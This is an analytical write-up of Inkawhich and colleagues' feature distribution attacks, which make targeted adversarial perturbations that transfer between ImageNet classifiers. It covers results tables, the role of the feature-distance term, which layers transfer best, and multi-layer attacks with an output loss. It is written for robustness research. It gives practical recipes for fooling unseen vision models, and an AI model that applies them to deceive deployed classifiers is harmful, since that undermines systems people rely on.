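In the full test, Inkawhich and colleagues used each surrogate to attack the other and VGG19. They picked a random target class for each source picture and averaged the results over four random sets of 10,000 pictures, with standard deviations below 1%. The two baselines were TMIM and targeted projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes similar small steps but starts from a random point and uses no momentum. Each cell below gives the error rate and then the targeted success rate, in per cent.

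| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.4 / 0.6 | 23.1 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.5 | 22.4 / 0.3 |
| TMIM | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| FDA, plain | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
| FDA, minimise-source | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
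| FDA, feature-distance | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

Targeted success when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 was 2.2% with TMIM, 18.1% with the plain attack, 23.4% with minimise-source and 30.9% with feature-distance. The order is the same in every column, and the best version's success rate is 8 to 21 times TMIM's. Feature-based targeting worked on 1,000 classes once a classifier replaced the single picture used by the Activation Attack, which had reached 2.6% on the same transfer in its own ImageNet test.

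FDA also causes a larger share of errors that land on the target class. When TMIM made ResNet-50 misclassify an image, the network chose the target class in about 5% of cases, compared with 28% for plain FDA and 38% for FDA with the feature-distance term. Minimise-source had the highest error rate of any version, 91.9%, but only a quarter of those errors landed on the target, as one would expect from a term that pushes the image out of its own class without regard to where it goes.

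The figures are more trustworthy because nearly all the targets were new, as Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen the layers using only ten classes, and because the results were close to those of the ten-class tests. In those earlier tests, the best version averaged 34% from DenseNet-121 and 18% from ResNet-50. However, the victims were the same networks in both sets of tests, so the results do not show whether the chosen layers work against an architecture that was not used to choose them. The later tests also leave out VGG19 as a surrogate because the attack had done badly from it, averaging 2.3% at its best layer in the ten-class tests.

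Surprisingly, about half of FDA's advantage over TMIM appears only when the attacker adds the feature-distance term, which contains no information about the target class and has a weight of one millionth. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the plain attack's rate was 15.9 points higher than TMIM's, and the term added another 12.8 points. Across the four pairs in the table, the term accounts for between 45% and 62% of the total gain.

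### How a weight of one millionth can matter

Inkawhich and colleagues give the intuitive reason that moving far from the starting point helps, but they do not explain how a term with such a small weight can have any effect. The explanation below is inferred from their equations, and no published measurement confirms it.

The attack minimises binary cross-entropy instead of maximising the probability directly, so with the extra term the loss is

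$$L = -\log p - \eta D.$$

Differentiating $-\log p$ with respect to the score gives $-(1-p)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla s \;-\; \eta\,\nabla D.$$

Only the class part of the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. Near the start, when $p$ is 0.0025, the class part is multiplied by almost 1 and the distance part by $10^{-6}$, so the distance has almost no effect. The two factors become equal once $1-p$ has fallen to $10^{-6}$. The table gives the distance part's share of the gradient, assuming $\nabla s$ and $\nabla D$ are equal in size.

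| Probability $p$ | Score $s$ | Factor on the class part, $1-p$ | Share of the feature-distance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0002% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 9% |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 50% |
| 0.9999999 | 16.1 | 0.0000001 | 91% |

In ordinary gradient descent this would still make no difference, because a gradient of one millionth would barely move the picture. But the momentum loop normalises every gradient and takes steps of fixed size, so a gradient that has shrunk a millionfold moves the picture as far as the first one did. Only the relative size of the parts matters, and beyond a score of about 14 the distance part is larger.

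The assumption that $\nabla s$ and $\nabla D$ are equal in size has only a modest effect on the crossover. If $\nabla s$ were ten times as large as $\nabla D$, the crossover would come at a score of 16.1 instead of 13.8, because each factor of ten raises it by 2.3 points.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the score rises fast during the attack's ten steps. To measure how well a layer separates the classes, Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed pictures in tiny steps, for example 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how many it took to bring an auxiliary classifier to 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% for another class took roughly 40 to 100 more steps than for the picture's own class. At that step size, 100 steps add up to 0.005, which is less than a single step of the real attack (1.6/255, or 0.0063). If pictures start close to the threshold for their own class, the target classifier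 would pass 99.9% after one or two of the ten steps. Its score would then be 6.9, halfway to the crossover, with eight or nine steps left. This estimate is rough, since many tiny steps can follow a curved path that one large step would miss.

Rounding may cause the switch anyway. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid probability rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. The class part of the gradient is then typically zero, so the distance part determines the direction at any positive weight.

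On this account, $\eta$ sets the confidence at which the attack switches from the class to the distance, rather than how much the distance counts over the whole attack. The attack works on the class until $p$ reaches about $1-\eta$, and on the distance after that. If this lowers $p$ too much, the class part recovers at once, and at $p = 0.999$ it is again a thousand times larger than the distance part. The effect resembles moving as far away as possible under the constraint of staying inside the class. The change is gradual because the running total keeps every earlier gradient at full weight. If the switch came after the fifth step, the total would not hold equal numbers of each kind of gradient until the tenth.

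The distance term may also push the features towards the target class. In feature space, its gradient points along the displacement so far. By the time this term dominates, that displacement leads from goose features towards fire-truck features, and the term extends it. This could explain why a term without any class information raises *targeted* success. The plain attack also keeps moving, because its loss has no second term and normalisation therefore removes the factor $1-p$. But it keeps increasing the output of a single classifier with 40 million weights, and its later steps may increasingly exploit quirks of that classifier that the victim does not share.

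The same reasoning fits the minimise-source results. Suppose the target's probability has reached 0.99 while the true class still has 0.5. The factor $1-p$ reduces the target term's contribution to the gradient to 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. The source term contributes 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, if it is also a cross-entropy, and 0.05 if it is a plain probability. In either case, most of the gradient now pushes away from the true class, despite the weight of 0.8 on the target, and this version did cause the most errors.

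Maximising the score $s$ directly, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation, because the gradient of $s$ has no factor $1-p$. If the explanation is right, the plain attack should perform about as before, and adding the feature-distance term at a weight of $10^{-6}$ should no longer improve on its success rate. Recording the score at each step would be a more direct check. For now, the best supporting evidence is that a second search also led to very small weights. For *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues searched again with new auxiliary classifiers and settled on $10^{-5}$ for ResNet-50 and $10^{-6}$ for DenseNet-121, which would put the crossover at scores of 11.5 and 13.8.

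### Untargeted versions

An attacker who wants any wrong label, rather than a specific one, can reverse the method. The paper's untargeted FDA lowers the auxiliary classifier's probability for the true class. A second version adds the feature-distance term, and a third maximises the distance $D$ alone, without the classifier.

This last attack needs no labels, training data or auxiliary network. It must start from a slightly perturbed image, because at the clean image the distance is zero and has no gradient to follow.

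Inkawhich and colleagues tested all three versions with VGG19 as the victim and tighter perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255. The combined version was generally the strongest. Averaged over the two surrogates at their best layers, it reached an error rate of 37% at 4/255 and 79% at 8/255, which was 9 and 27 points above the best baseline. The version that only lowers the true class's probability often did worse than the ordinary momentum attack on the output.

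Using the distance alone usually came second, and it came first by a small margin when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate. The trained classifiers therefore added little to untargeted attacks beyond what came from pushing the feature map away from its original value. They are essential only when the attacker wants a particular class, such as fire truck, because increasing the distance doesn't direct the feature map toward any specific class.

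## Which layers transferred best in the 2020 experiments, and why

An attacker using FDA must first choose a layer of the surrogate. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack from one layer at a time, across most of the depth of three networks, and recorded how often the other two networks returned the target class. In all three, the layer that transferred best came well before the output.

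### The layer sweep

The experiments used DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG19, each as the surrogate against the other two, which gives six pairs. Inkawhich and colleagues tested 14 layers each in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, from early in the second stage to the logits. They tested ten in VGG19, leaving out its first eight convolutions because perturbing them had very little effect on classification. The images came from the ten classes with auxiliary classifiers at every layer, and each image was attacked nine times, once towards each of the other classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so each layer was tested with at most 4,500 attacks per pair.

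The table gives the best layer for the feature-distance version, which had the highest targeted success. Depth counts every convolutional and fully connected layer up to that point.

| Surrogate | Best single layer | Grid size | Depth | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | End of the third dense block (6,12,24) | 14 × 14 | 87 of 121 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | Fifth of six blocks in the third stage (3,4,5) | 14 × 14 | 37 of 50 | 18% |
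| VGG19 | Sixth of eight convolutions with 512 filters | 14 × 14 | 14 of 19 | 2.3% |

Using these layers, the attack beat the best baseline's targeted success rate by 32 percentage points from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, by 17 from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and by 2 from VGG19 to ResNet-50. The exact position of VGG19's peak is the least certain of the three because even there, the attack had at most about a hundred targeted successes per victim model.

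All three peaks lie between 72% and 74% of the way through the network, but peaks in other experiments fell outside this range. In the Activation Attack's earlier CIFAR-10 tests, DenseNet-121 peaked later and VGG19 earlier. In ResNet-50s that Inkawhich and colleagues later trained on only 15 classes, the best layer moved into the last stage. The best layer therefore depends on the architecture, the task and perhaps the attack.

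For each surrogate, the curve of success against depth had nearly the same shape for both victims, as it had in 2019. This is convenient for attackers, and it suggests that the best layer depends on some property of the surrogate, or of the auxiliary classifiers trained on it, rather than on the victim. The result doesn't identify that property, and it comes from only two victims per surrogate. The later test with all 1,000 classes covered only the layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 that had transferred best, so it cannot show whether other layers would now do better.

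The error rate followed a different pattern. Attacks from early layers made the victims misclassify many pictures, but seldom as the target class. Early features represent properties such as edges and colours. A classifier trained on them might learn to associate fire trucks with large red areas and straight edges. Later layers amplify a perturbation that strengthens these cues, so the later features change a great deal. But many other classes share these cues, so the change does not favour fire trucks in particular.

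### From task-specific to model-specific features

Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesize that the peaks occur because features change from task-specific to model-specific at some depth. Earlier layers lack a fully formed representation of a class such as fire truck for an attack to target, while later layers represent the class in a way specific to the surrogate. If so, the peak of the targeted success curve directly marks where the change happens.

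They present the idea as an extension of two earlier theories, about general features and about convergent ones. Neither theory's original experiments tested it.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other network's classes. If the result was as accurate as a network trained entirely on those classes, the copied features were general. Accuracy was almost unchanged with one or two copied layers, dropped slightly with three, and dropped more clearly with four to seven.

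"Specific" here means specific to a set of classes. Both networks had the same architecture, so the experiment cannot show whether late features are specific to a model. A control in the same paper is more relevant to that question. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers of a network and retrained the rest on the *same* classes. Accuracy fell when they froze the layers up to the middle of the network, especially the first four or five, but was nearly back to normal when they froze the first six. They concluded that neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining the upper layers alone could not recover. If that counts as being specific to one model, it was strongest in the middle of the network and weak near the output, the opposite of what the 2020 explanation would suggest.

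In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design from different random starting weights and compared their features directly. For each channel in one network, they found the channel in another whose activations correlated most closely with it. The table shows how many channels had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Channels without a match |
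|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

By this measure, the networks shared least in the fourth of five convolutional layers, which is some evidence against the theory that networks share features well into their depth. But two layers can hold the same information in different combinations of channels, so Li and colleagues also tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels. The predictions were poor for the third to fifth layers, though they could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

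Later methods that compare whole layers instead of single channels further support this account. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews this research and reports that layers tend to match layers at a similar depth, whether early, middle or late, even between different architectures. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), networks trained with and without labels have strikingly similar intermediate layers but different final ones. This fits the account, although a network trained without labels has an obvious reason to end differently. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, which studies networks trained to generate perturbations, also identifies mid-level features as shared between architectures. These findings make it plausible that features diverge late, but they do not show that the change happens at block 3,4,5 of ResNet-50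 or at any other specific layer.

### Disruption through both networks

Inkawhich and colleagues used their auxiliary classifiers for four measurements meant to explain the peaks. The most informative is *disruption*, the rise in the target class's probability at one layer of a network $f$, which may be the surrogate or the victim:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(t \mid f_l(x)).$$

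Measuring it in a victim requires training auxiliary classifiers on the victim's layers. The researchers could do this because they had all three networks, but an attacker with an unseen victim could not.

This example uses the goose picture again, with fire truck as the target class, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. The probabilities below are invented.

| Layer | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Disruption |
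|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, block 3,4,5 | 0.0025 | 0.9995 | 0.997 |
| DenseNet-121, end of third block | 0.004 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| DenseNet-121, last layer | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.250 |

The first row shows only that the attack met its objective, which was to raise this probability. The second row is evidence of transfer, since the attack never used DenseNet-121 or the classifiers trained on it. Much of the effect is gone by the last layer, so the victim model may well return another label.

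Disruption is a difference of probabilities, so it levels off as the probability nears 1. Raising the classifier's score from −6 to 0 adds about 0.4975 to the disruption, as does raising it from 0 to 6. Raising it from 6 to 14 adds only 0.0025, even if the features move much further. An average disruption of 0.8 can also mean either that the probability rose by 0.8 for every picture, or that it rose by nearly 1 for four fifths of them and hardly at all for the rest.

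Attacks from the first layers raised the target's probability most in early layers and less in later ones. TMIM and the attacks from the last layers had a large effect at the end of the surrogate but a much smaller one at the end of the victim. Only attacks from the best layers, or layers close to them, caused high disruption through most of both networks. Average disruption reached about 80% at some layer of a victim when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, but never exceeded about 40% when it was VGG19.

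Inkawhich and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the measurement for *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, using 5,000 attacked images per method and new convolutional auxiliary classifiers. TMIM again caused very little disruption anywhere in the victim. The single-layer attack caused a lot of disruption in the intermediate layers, more in the surrogate than in the victim, but the disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers of both.

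That final drop is a problem for the account. If the best layer fully represents the concept of the target class, at least the surrogate should return that class when the features match the concept, but often it did not. There is a similar gap for the victims. Disruption peaked at about 80%, while even the best attacks averaged 34% targeted success. Perhaps the later layers also use other information that still indicates the original class. Or the auxiliary classifiers may assign the attacked pictures probabilities that are too high, as classifiers trained to estimate density ratios can do when features lie far from the training data. Disruption alone cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because the auxiliary classifiers would give high probabilities in either case.

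### Agreement with the output

The second measurement, *discrepancy*, compares what the auxiliary classifiers and the surrogate itself make of a picture. For a given layer, the ten auxiliary classifiers each produce a score. Applying the softmax function to the ten scores gives probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$, and applying it to the surrogate's logits for the same ten classes gives $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$. Discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

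$$D_{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_{c} a_c \log \frac{a_c}{b_c},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the auxiliary classifiers split evenly between goose and owl while the surrogate gives goose 0.99 and owl 0.01, the discrepancy is about 1.6. If they give goose 0.95 and owl 0.05, it falls to 0.04.

Inkawhich and colleagues averaged this over 500 images and plotted its inverse, which they called correlation. Correlation was low in early layers and high in late ones, and it began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best in each network. They suggest this rise may directly explain why attacks on later layers transfer less well. Past the best layer, the auxiliary classifiers follow the surrogate's own output more and more closely, so an attack on them overfits to the surrogate.

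The sharp rise may come from the way Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the data. They give no formula for the inverse of the discrepancy, but their axis runs up to 250, which suggests a reciprocal. If the discrepancy halved at each layer, from 1 at the first to about 0.004 at the ninth, its reciprocal would double at each layer, from 1 to 256. The plot would look flat at first and then turn steeply upwards, even though the discrepancy shrank by the same factor at every layer.

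The surrogate labels most clean pictures correctly, so any auxiliary classifier that becomes more accurate will agree more with the surrogate's output, even without overfitting. To check for overfitting, one could compare the same auxiliary classifiers with the output of a different network. If their agreement with ResNet-50's output kept rising after block 3,4,5 while their agreement with DenseNet-121's levelled off, the later layers would be specific to ResNet-50. If both rose together, the classifiers would just be becoming more accurate. The paper does not include this comparison, which would need no new attacks or training.

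### Saliency and separability

A saliency map shows how strongly a classifier's score responds to each pixel. Inkawhich and colleagues made such maps for a handful of pictures with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of a picture. They mapped the auxiliary classifier for each picture's true class at different depths of DenseNet-121. At early layers, the maps covered large areas across the whole picture. From the late part of the third block, they focused on the same specific regions that mattered to the output layer. This fits the idea that the class concept is complete by then, but it only helps explain why success rises before the peak. The maps look alike at the best layer and at the output, so they don't explain why attacks from the output are so much worse.

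*Separability* is measured with the same step-counting test used to estimate how fast an attack raises the score. It is how many more steps, on average, a picture needs to reach 99.9% for another class than for its own. If a goose picture needs 5 steps to reach 99.9% for goose and 75 for fire truck, the difference is 70.

Every layer showed some separability, even those near the input. DenseNet-121 generally had the most and VGG19 by far the least, matching the order of their success as surrogates. Inkawhich and colleagues reason that when class distributions are well separated, it is clearer which class an attack is moving towards. But the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because low separability means a small perturbation can reach the target class, leaving an attack with a fixed limit more room to go further into it. The measure also counts steps in pixel values,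 not distance between features, so a network that reacts strongly to small changes in its input will score low even if its classes lie far apart.

### Why VGG19 was a poor surrogate

VGG19's low disruption and low separability describe its weakness as a surrogate but hardly explain it. If its perturbations don't move other networks toward the target class, both the disruption in those networks and the success rate will be low.

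The auxiliary classifiers don't fully explain the poor transfer, because related networks also transfer poorly without them. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), an ordinary cross-entropy attack on the output of VGG-16 had an average targeted success rate of 0.2%. The paper's scheme, which attacks local regions of the image as well as the whole, raised this to 10.2%, so a surrogate's apparent weakness also depends a good deal on the attack.

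Both of the better surrogates have skip connections, which carry feature maps past one or more layers, and VGG19 has none. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) found that these connections make transferable examples easier to generate. An attack transfers better still if it takes more of its gradient from the skip connections and less from the blocks they bypass. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends this work. The 2020 sweep cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on class separability, because VGG19, the only surrogate without skip connections, also had the least separable classes.

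A single VGG network may not be typical of other VGG networks either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) used four of them as surrogates against commercial image-recognition services. Using VGG-16 instead of VGG-11 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 percentage points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 differed from VGG-11 by less than 0.1 points. Those attacks differed from FDA, but the results suggest that a sweep over VGG-16's layers might have produced quite different results.

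### Other explanations for the peaks

Even for the two good surrogates, the peak is weak evidence of a change in the features. Inkawhich and colleagues infer where the change occurs from the peak itself, so a peak at any layer would have fit their account. Testing that account requires locating the change by some other means and then checking whether the peak is there. Discrepancy and saliency were attempts to do this, but both rely on the same auxiliary classifiers as the attack. The experiments also covered only three convolutional networks and no transformers.

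The quality of these classifiers is a serious alternative explanation. It limits how well an attack from any layer can work, and Inkawhich and colleagues do not report how accurate the classifiers were at each layer. The classifiers all had the same design, but their inputs varied greatly in size. In DenseNet-121, the feature map grows from 62,720 numbers after the second layer of the third block to 200,704 at the block's end, then shrinks to 28,224 two layers into the last block. The best layer comes just before this roughly sevenfold drop in the size of the classifier's input.

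In DenseNet-121, channels accumulate within a block, so the feature map at the end of the third block contains the output of all 24 layers in that block. An attack on this map targets features from a range of depths, so its success is poor evidence about any single depth.

When Inkawhich and colleagues replaced the classifiers with convolutional ones, the best single layer of ResNet-50 stayed at 3,4,5, but DenseNet-121's moved from the end of the third block to the 18th of that block's 24 layers. The surrogate had not changed, and the new search also included the old best layer. If the best layer depended only on the surrogate's features, changing the classifiers should not have moved it. The shift may be partly chance, since the search used only 200 source pictures. If each was attacked once, a success rate of 20% would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, enough to reverse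 the order of two layers with similar success rates.

The new classifiers also seem to have made single-layer attacks weaker. With targets drawn at random from all 1,000 classes, targeted success fell from 30.9% to 20.4% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and from 24.3% to 19.4% in the other direction. The two papers also used different step sizes and images, so the classifiers may not account for the whole drop. Still, if changing the classifiers can lower success by up to ten points even at layers chosen because they worked well, differences in classifier quality could explain much of the curve's shape.

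The path of the gradient offers another explanation. An attack that uses a late layer passes its gradient back through more of the surrogate than one that uses an early layer, and each extra layer may add noise specific to that network. Success would then rise with depth as the classes become distinct and fall as this noise builds up, even if the kind of features stayed the same. The skip-connection method gives this some support, because it improves transfer by changing only the gradient. In targeted attacks, however, its gain is small, several times smaller than FDA's lead over TMIM. When Inkawhich and colleagues added the method to TMIM, success rose from 3.0% to 4.5% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 2.3% to 4.7% in the other direction.

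The loss function may also partly explain why attacks on the output had low success. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attacked the output of ResNet-50 and found that adversarial images transferred to VGG-16 much better when the attack raised the target's logit than when it lowered the cross-entropy. Both attacks used the same surrogate and layer, so the low success rate of the cross-entropy attack does not by itself show that the output is too specific to the surrogate.

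The main remaining evidence for the account is the disruption inside the victim networks. Auxiliary classifiers trained on a victim, which play no part in the attack, respond strongly to images made from the surrogate's middle layers but hardly at all to TMIM's images. This result held with two classifier designs. It shows that perturbing the middle layers of one network can produce evidence of the target class in the middle layers of another. There is much less evidence that a distinct turning point exists or that the peak marks it.

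### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could control for the quality of the auxiliary classifiers by training several designs at every layer, choosing those with similar accuracy on held-out images, and repeating the sweep. If the peaks stayed at the same layers, classifier quality would no longer explain them.

Another test would use two copies of ResNet-50, trained from different random starting weights, as surrogate and victim. Inkawhich and colleagues describe late features as too specific to the architecture. If that is right, late-layer attacks should do much better when the victim shares the surrogate's architecture, and success should fall less after the peak. But in their TMIM attacks, which target the network's output, sharing a design hardly helped for ResNet. The targeted success rate from ResNet-50 was 3.2% on ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design, and 3.0%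 on DenseNet-121. Sharing a design helped more for DenseNet, where the rate from DenseNet-121 was 5.5% on the related DenseNet-201 and 2.3% on ResNet-50. Late features may therefore be specific to a particular trained network more than to its architecture.

Researchers could locate the change in features without an attack by using model stitching, which *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) describes. They would join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with one simple layer, such as a 1 × 1 convolution, and train only that layer. The combined network's accuracy indicates how well the second network can use the first one's features. If the 2020 explanation is right, ResNet-50's features should work well in DenseNet-121 up to block 3,4,5 and less well after it.

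*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that stitching worked almost perfectly between networks of the same design trained on the same data, which would leave no decline to find. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes. With small ResNets, they got high accuracy even when the features came from a much later layer than the one they replaced. They suspect that the joining layer finds features that give the right answer but differ from those the receiving network normally receives. This would hide differences between late layers in particular, since the classes are already distinct there. Training the joining layer to reproduce the receiving network's features as well as its answers might avoid the problem.

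With a reliable stitching test, researchers could predict the best layer of many new surrogates before running any attacks. The sample should include networks with and without skip connections, and networks whose feature maps shrink at different depths. If transfer peaked at the predicted layers, that would support the account. If it peaked near the end of the 14 × 14 stage regardless of the stitching results, the size of the feature map would be the better explanation.

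## Combining several layers with the output loss

A single-layer attack can make the surrogate's middle features match the target class almost perfectly while the surrogate still returns another label. If the attack fails on the surrogate, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on another network. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues therefore added the surrogate's output loss to the objective and used auxiliary classifiers at several layers at once. Together, these changes raised targeted success to about three times that of the single-layer attack when the surrogate was ResNet-50, and to more than twice when it was DenseNet-121.

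### The objectives

The starting point is the single-layer attack with the feature-distance term, written FDA(1). Let $D_l$ be the relative distance at layer $l$ and $J$ the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class. FDA+xent subtracts this loss ("xent" is short for cross-entropy):

$$\max_\delta \; p(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta D_l - \gamma J(x+\delta, t).$$

FDA(N) leaves the output alone and sums the single-layer objective over a set $L$ of $N$ layers:

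$$\max_\delta \; \sum_{l \in L} \lambda_l \left[\, p(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta D_l \,\right], \qquad \sum_{l \in L} \lambda_l = 1.$$

Inkawhich and colleagues gave every layer the same weight, $\lambda_l = 1/N$. Subtracting $\gamma J$ from the sum gives the full attack, FDA(N)+xent. To get the goose classified as a fire truck using five layers of ResNet-50, the attacker attaches five fire-truck classifiers at different depths and passes the picture through the network. They then add up the weighted classifier losses and the weighted output loss, and follow the gradient of the total. The momentum loop stays the same.

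The case for the output loss is based on a measurement in the first FDA paper, which found little agreement between the auxiliary classifiers at the best transfer layer and the surrogate's own output. Inkawhich and colleagues first took this as a good sign, because it suggested that the features at that layer were not yet specific to the surrogate. In the later paper they treat it as a weakness, because an attack that ignores the output does not reliably produce the target label on the surrogate. If the first view is right and late layers transfer badly because they follow the surrogate's output too closely, adding the output loss should hurt the attack on victim models. It should help if the single-layer attack instead falls short because the surrogate's later layers undo its effect.

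A line search gave $\gamma = 10^{-4}$ for both surrogates. Even a weight this small may matter, because the saturation that may explain the feature-distance term would apply here as well. If the gradients are of similar size, the output loss outweighs a single auxiliary classifier once the classifier's probability passes about 0.9999. It then outweighs the distance term until the surrogate gives the target class a probability of about 0.9 (ResNet-50, with $\eta = 10^{-5}$) or 0.99 (DenseNet-121, with $\eta = 10^{-6}$). The attack would thus work first on the middle features, then on the surrogate's label, and last on distance. This is an untested inference from the equations.

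Saturation would also make the equal weights $\lambda_l$ misleading. Suppose one layer's classifier gives fire truck a probability of 0.999 and another layer's gives it 0.6. The factors $1-p$ are then 0.001 and 0.4, so the second layer counts 400 times as much in the next step. The attack would mostly work on whichever layer gives fire truck the lowest probability.

### A smaller auxiliary classifier

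The new classifiers have about 1.3 million weights at block 3,4,5 of ResNet-50, compared with 40 million in the first paper. They have two convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of size 3 by 3. Each convolution is followed by a ReLU and a pooling step that halves the grid, and one linear unit produces the score.

The filters slide over the whole grid, so the classifier can learn to recognise a wheel once instead of separately at each position. It is still somewhat sensitive to position because its last unit has a separate weight for each cell of the final grid, which is 3 by 3 at this block. Inkawhich and colleagues used the same design at every layer for simplicity, but note that a design fitted to each layer might model the features better.

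Each classifier trains on 8,000 batches of 64 pictures, half of them from its own class. That makes 256,000 positive examples drawn from only about 1,300 photographs, so each photograph appears about 200 times. Fewer than a fifth of the photographs of other classes appear at all. Dropout, which sets a random 30% of the last unit's inputs to zero during training, offers some protection against memorising the positive examples. The paper gives no accuracies for these classifiers, so it is hard to tell how well this works.

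### Choosing the layers

Inkawhich and colleagues chose which layers to combine with a greedy search instead of testing every set. There are 2,002 possible sets of five among the 14 layers they sampled in ResNet-50, and 4,368 among the 16 in DenseNet-121. Using 200 held-out images from the ImageNet validation set, they attacked from each layer alone and kept the one with the highest targeted success. They then tried every remaining layer as its partner, kept the best pair, and continued in the same way up to five layers, where the gains levelled off. This takes at most 60 tests for ResNet-50 and 70 for DenseNet-121. Each network served as the victim in the search for the other's layers.

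| Order added | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,4,5 | 6,12,18 |
| 2 | 3,4 | 6,12 |
| 3 | 3,4,2 | 6,12,10 |
| 4 | 3,4,6 | 6,12,24,8 |
| 5 | 3,3 | 6,10 |

After their first choice, both searches chose an earlier layer second, at the end of the 28 × 28 stage, and a later layer fourth. A layer does well in such a search only if it adds something that the layers already chosen do not provide. The single-layer attack changes the middle of the network most, and its effect is weaker in the early layers and fades in the last few. Adding an early layer and a late one fills these gaps. This explanation fits DenseNet-121 better than ResNet-50, because the fourth choice in ResNet-50 is only one block after the first, while in DenseNet-121 it is 14 layers after the first, inside the last block.

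Listed from deepest to shallowest, the layers of both networks joined the set in the order 4, 1, 3, 2, 5. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Inkawhich and colleagues suggested this pattern as a rule of thumb for attackers who want to skip the search, but did not claim that it holds for every surrogate. The pattern changed with the training data. For ResNet-50s trained on 15 classes, the same search picked five consecutive blocks, from 3,4,4 to 3,4,6,2, and nothing earlier. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) searched again on other 15-class networks and also found consecutive blocks in ResNet-50 (3,4,5 to 3,4,6,2), but widely spaced layers in DenseNet-121 (from 6,6 to 6,12,24,12).

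The order of the layers in the table is uncertain. In the full test from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, adding the second and third layers raised targeted success only from 20.4% to 22.2%, while adding the fourth nearly doubled it to 43.7%. The search could have chosen that fourth layer second but didn't. Perhaps the layer helps only when combined with the earlier ones, or perhaps 200 images were too few to rank the candidates.

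DenseNet-121's best single layer changed from 6,12,24 to 6,12,18, possibly because of the new auxiliary classifiers. But the first paper tested only the 14th, 20th, 22nd and 24th layers of the third block, so the 18th may have been the best all along.

### Results on ImageNet

TMIM's 3.0% comes from the main experiment, which used 75,000 targeted attacks for each pair of networks. The table gives the error rate and then the targeted success rate, in per cent, for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. With no auxiliary classifiers, only the output loss remains, so the attack is TMIM.

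| Auxiliary classifiers | Without output loss | With output loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 / 3.0 |
| One layer | 90.3 / 19.4 | 84.4 / 40.3 |
| Five layers | 94.2 / 38.6 | 90.9 / 57.9 |

The output loss achieves almost nothing alone, but it adds 21 percentage points to the single-layer attack, slightly more than adding four layers does. It still adds 19 points to the five-layer attack, so the two gains are nearly additive for this pair.

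The gains from using more layers and from adding the output loss overlap much more when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate. Against ResNet-50, the output loss adds 17 points with one layer but only 6 with five, for a final rate of 50.1%. The choice of layers probably explains the greater overlap. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, all five layers come before its last stage, so only the output loss acts on that stage. DenseNet-121's fourth layer is inside its last block, so matching features there already provides part of the output loss's effect.

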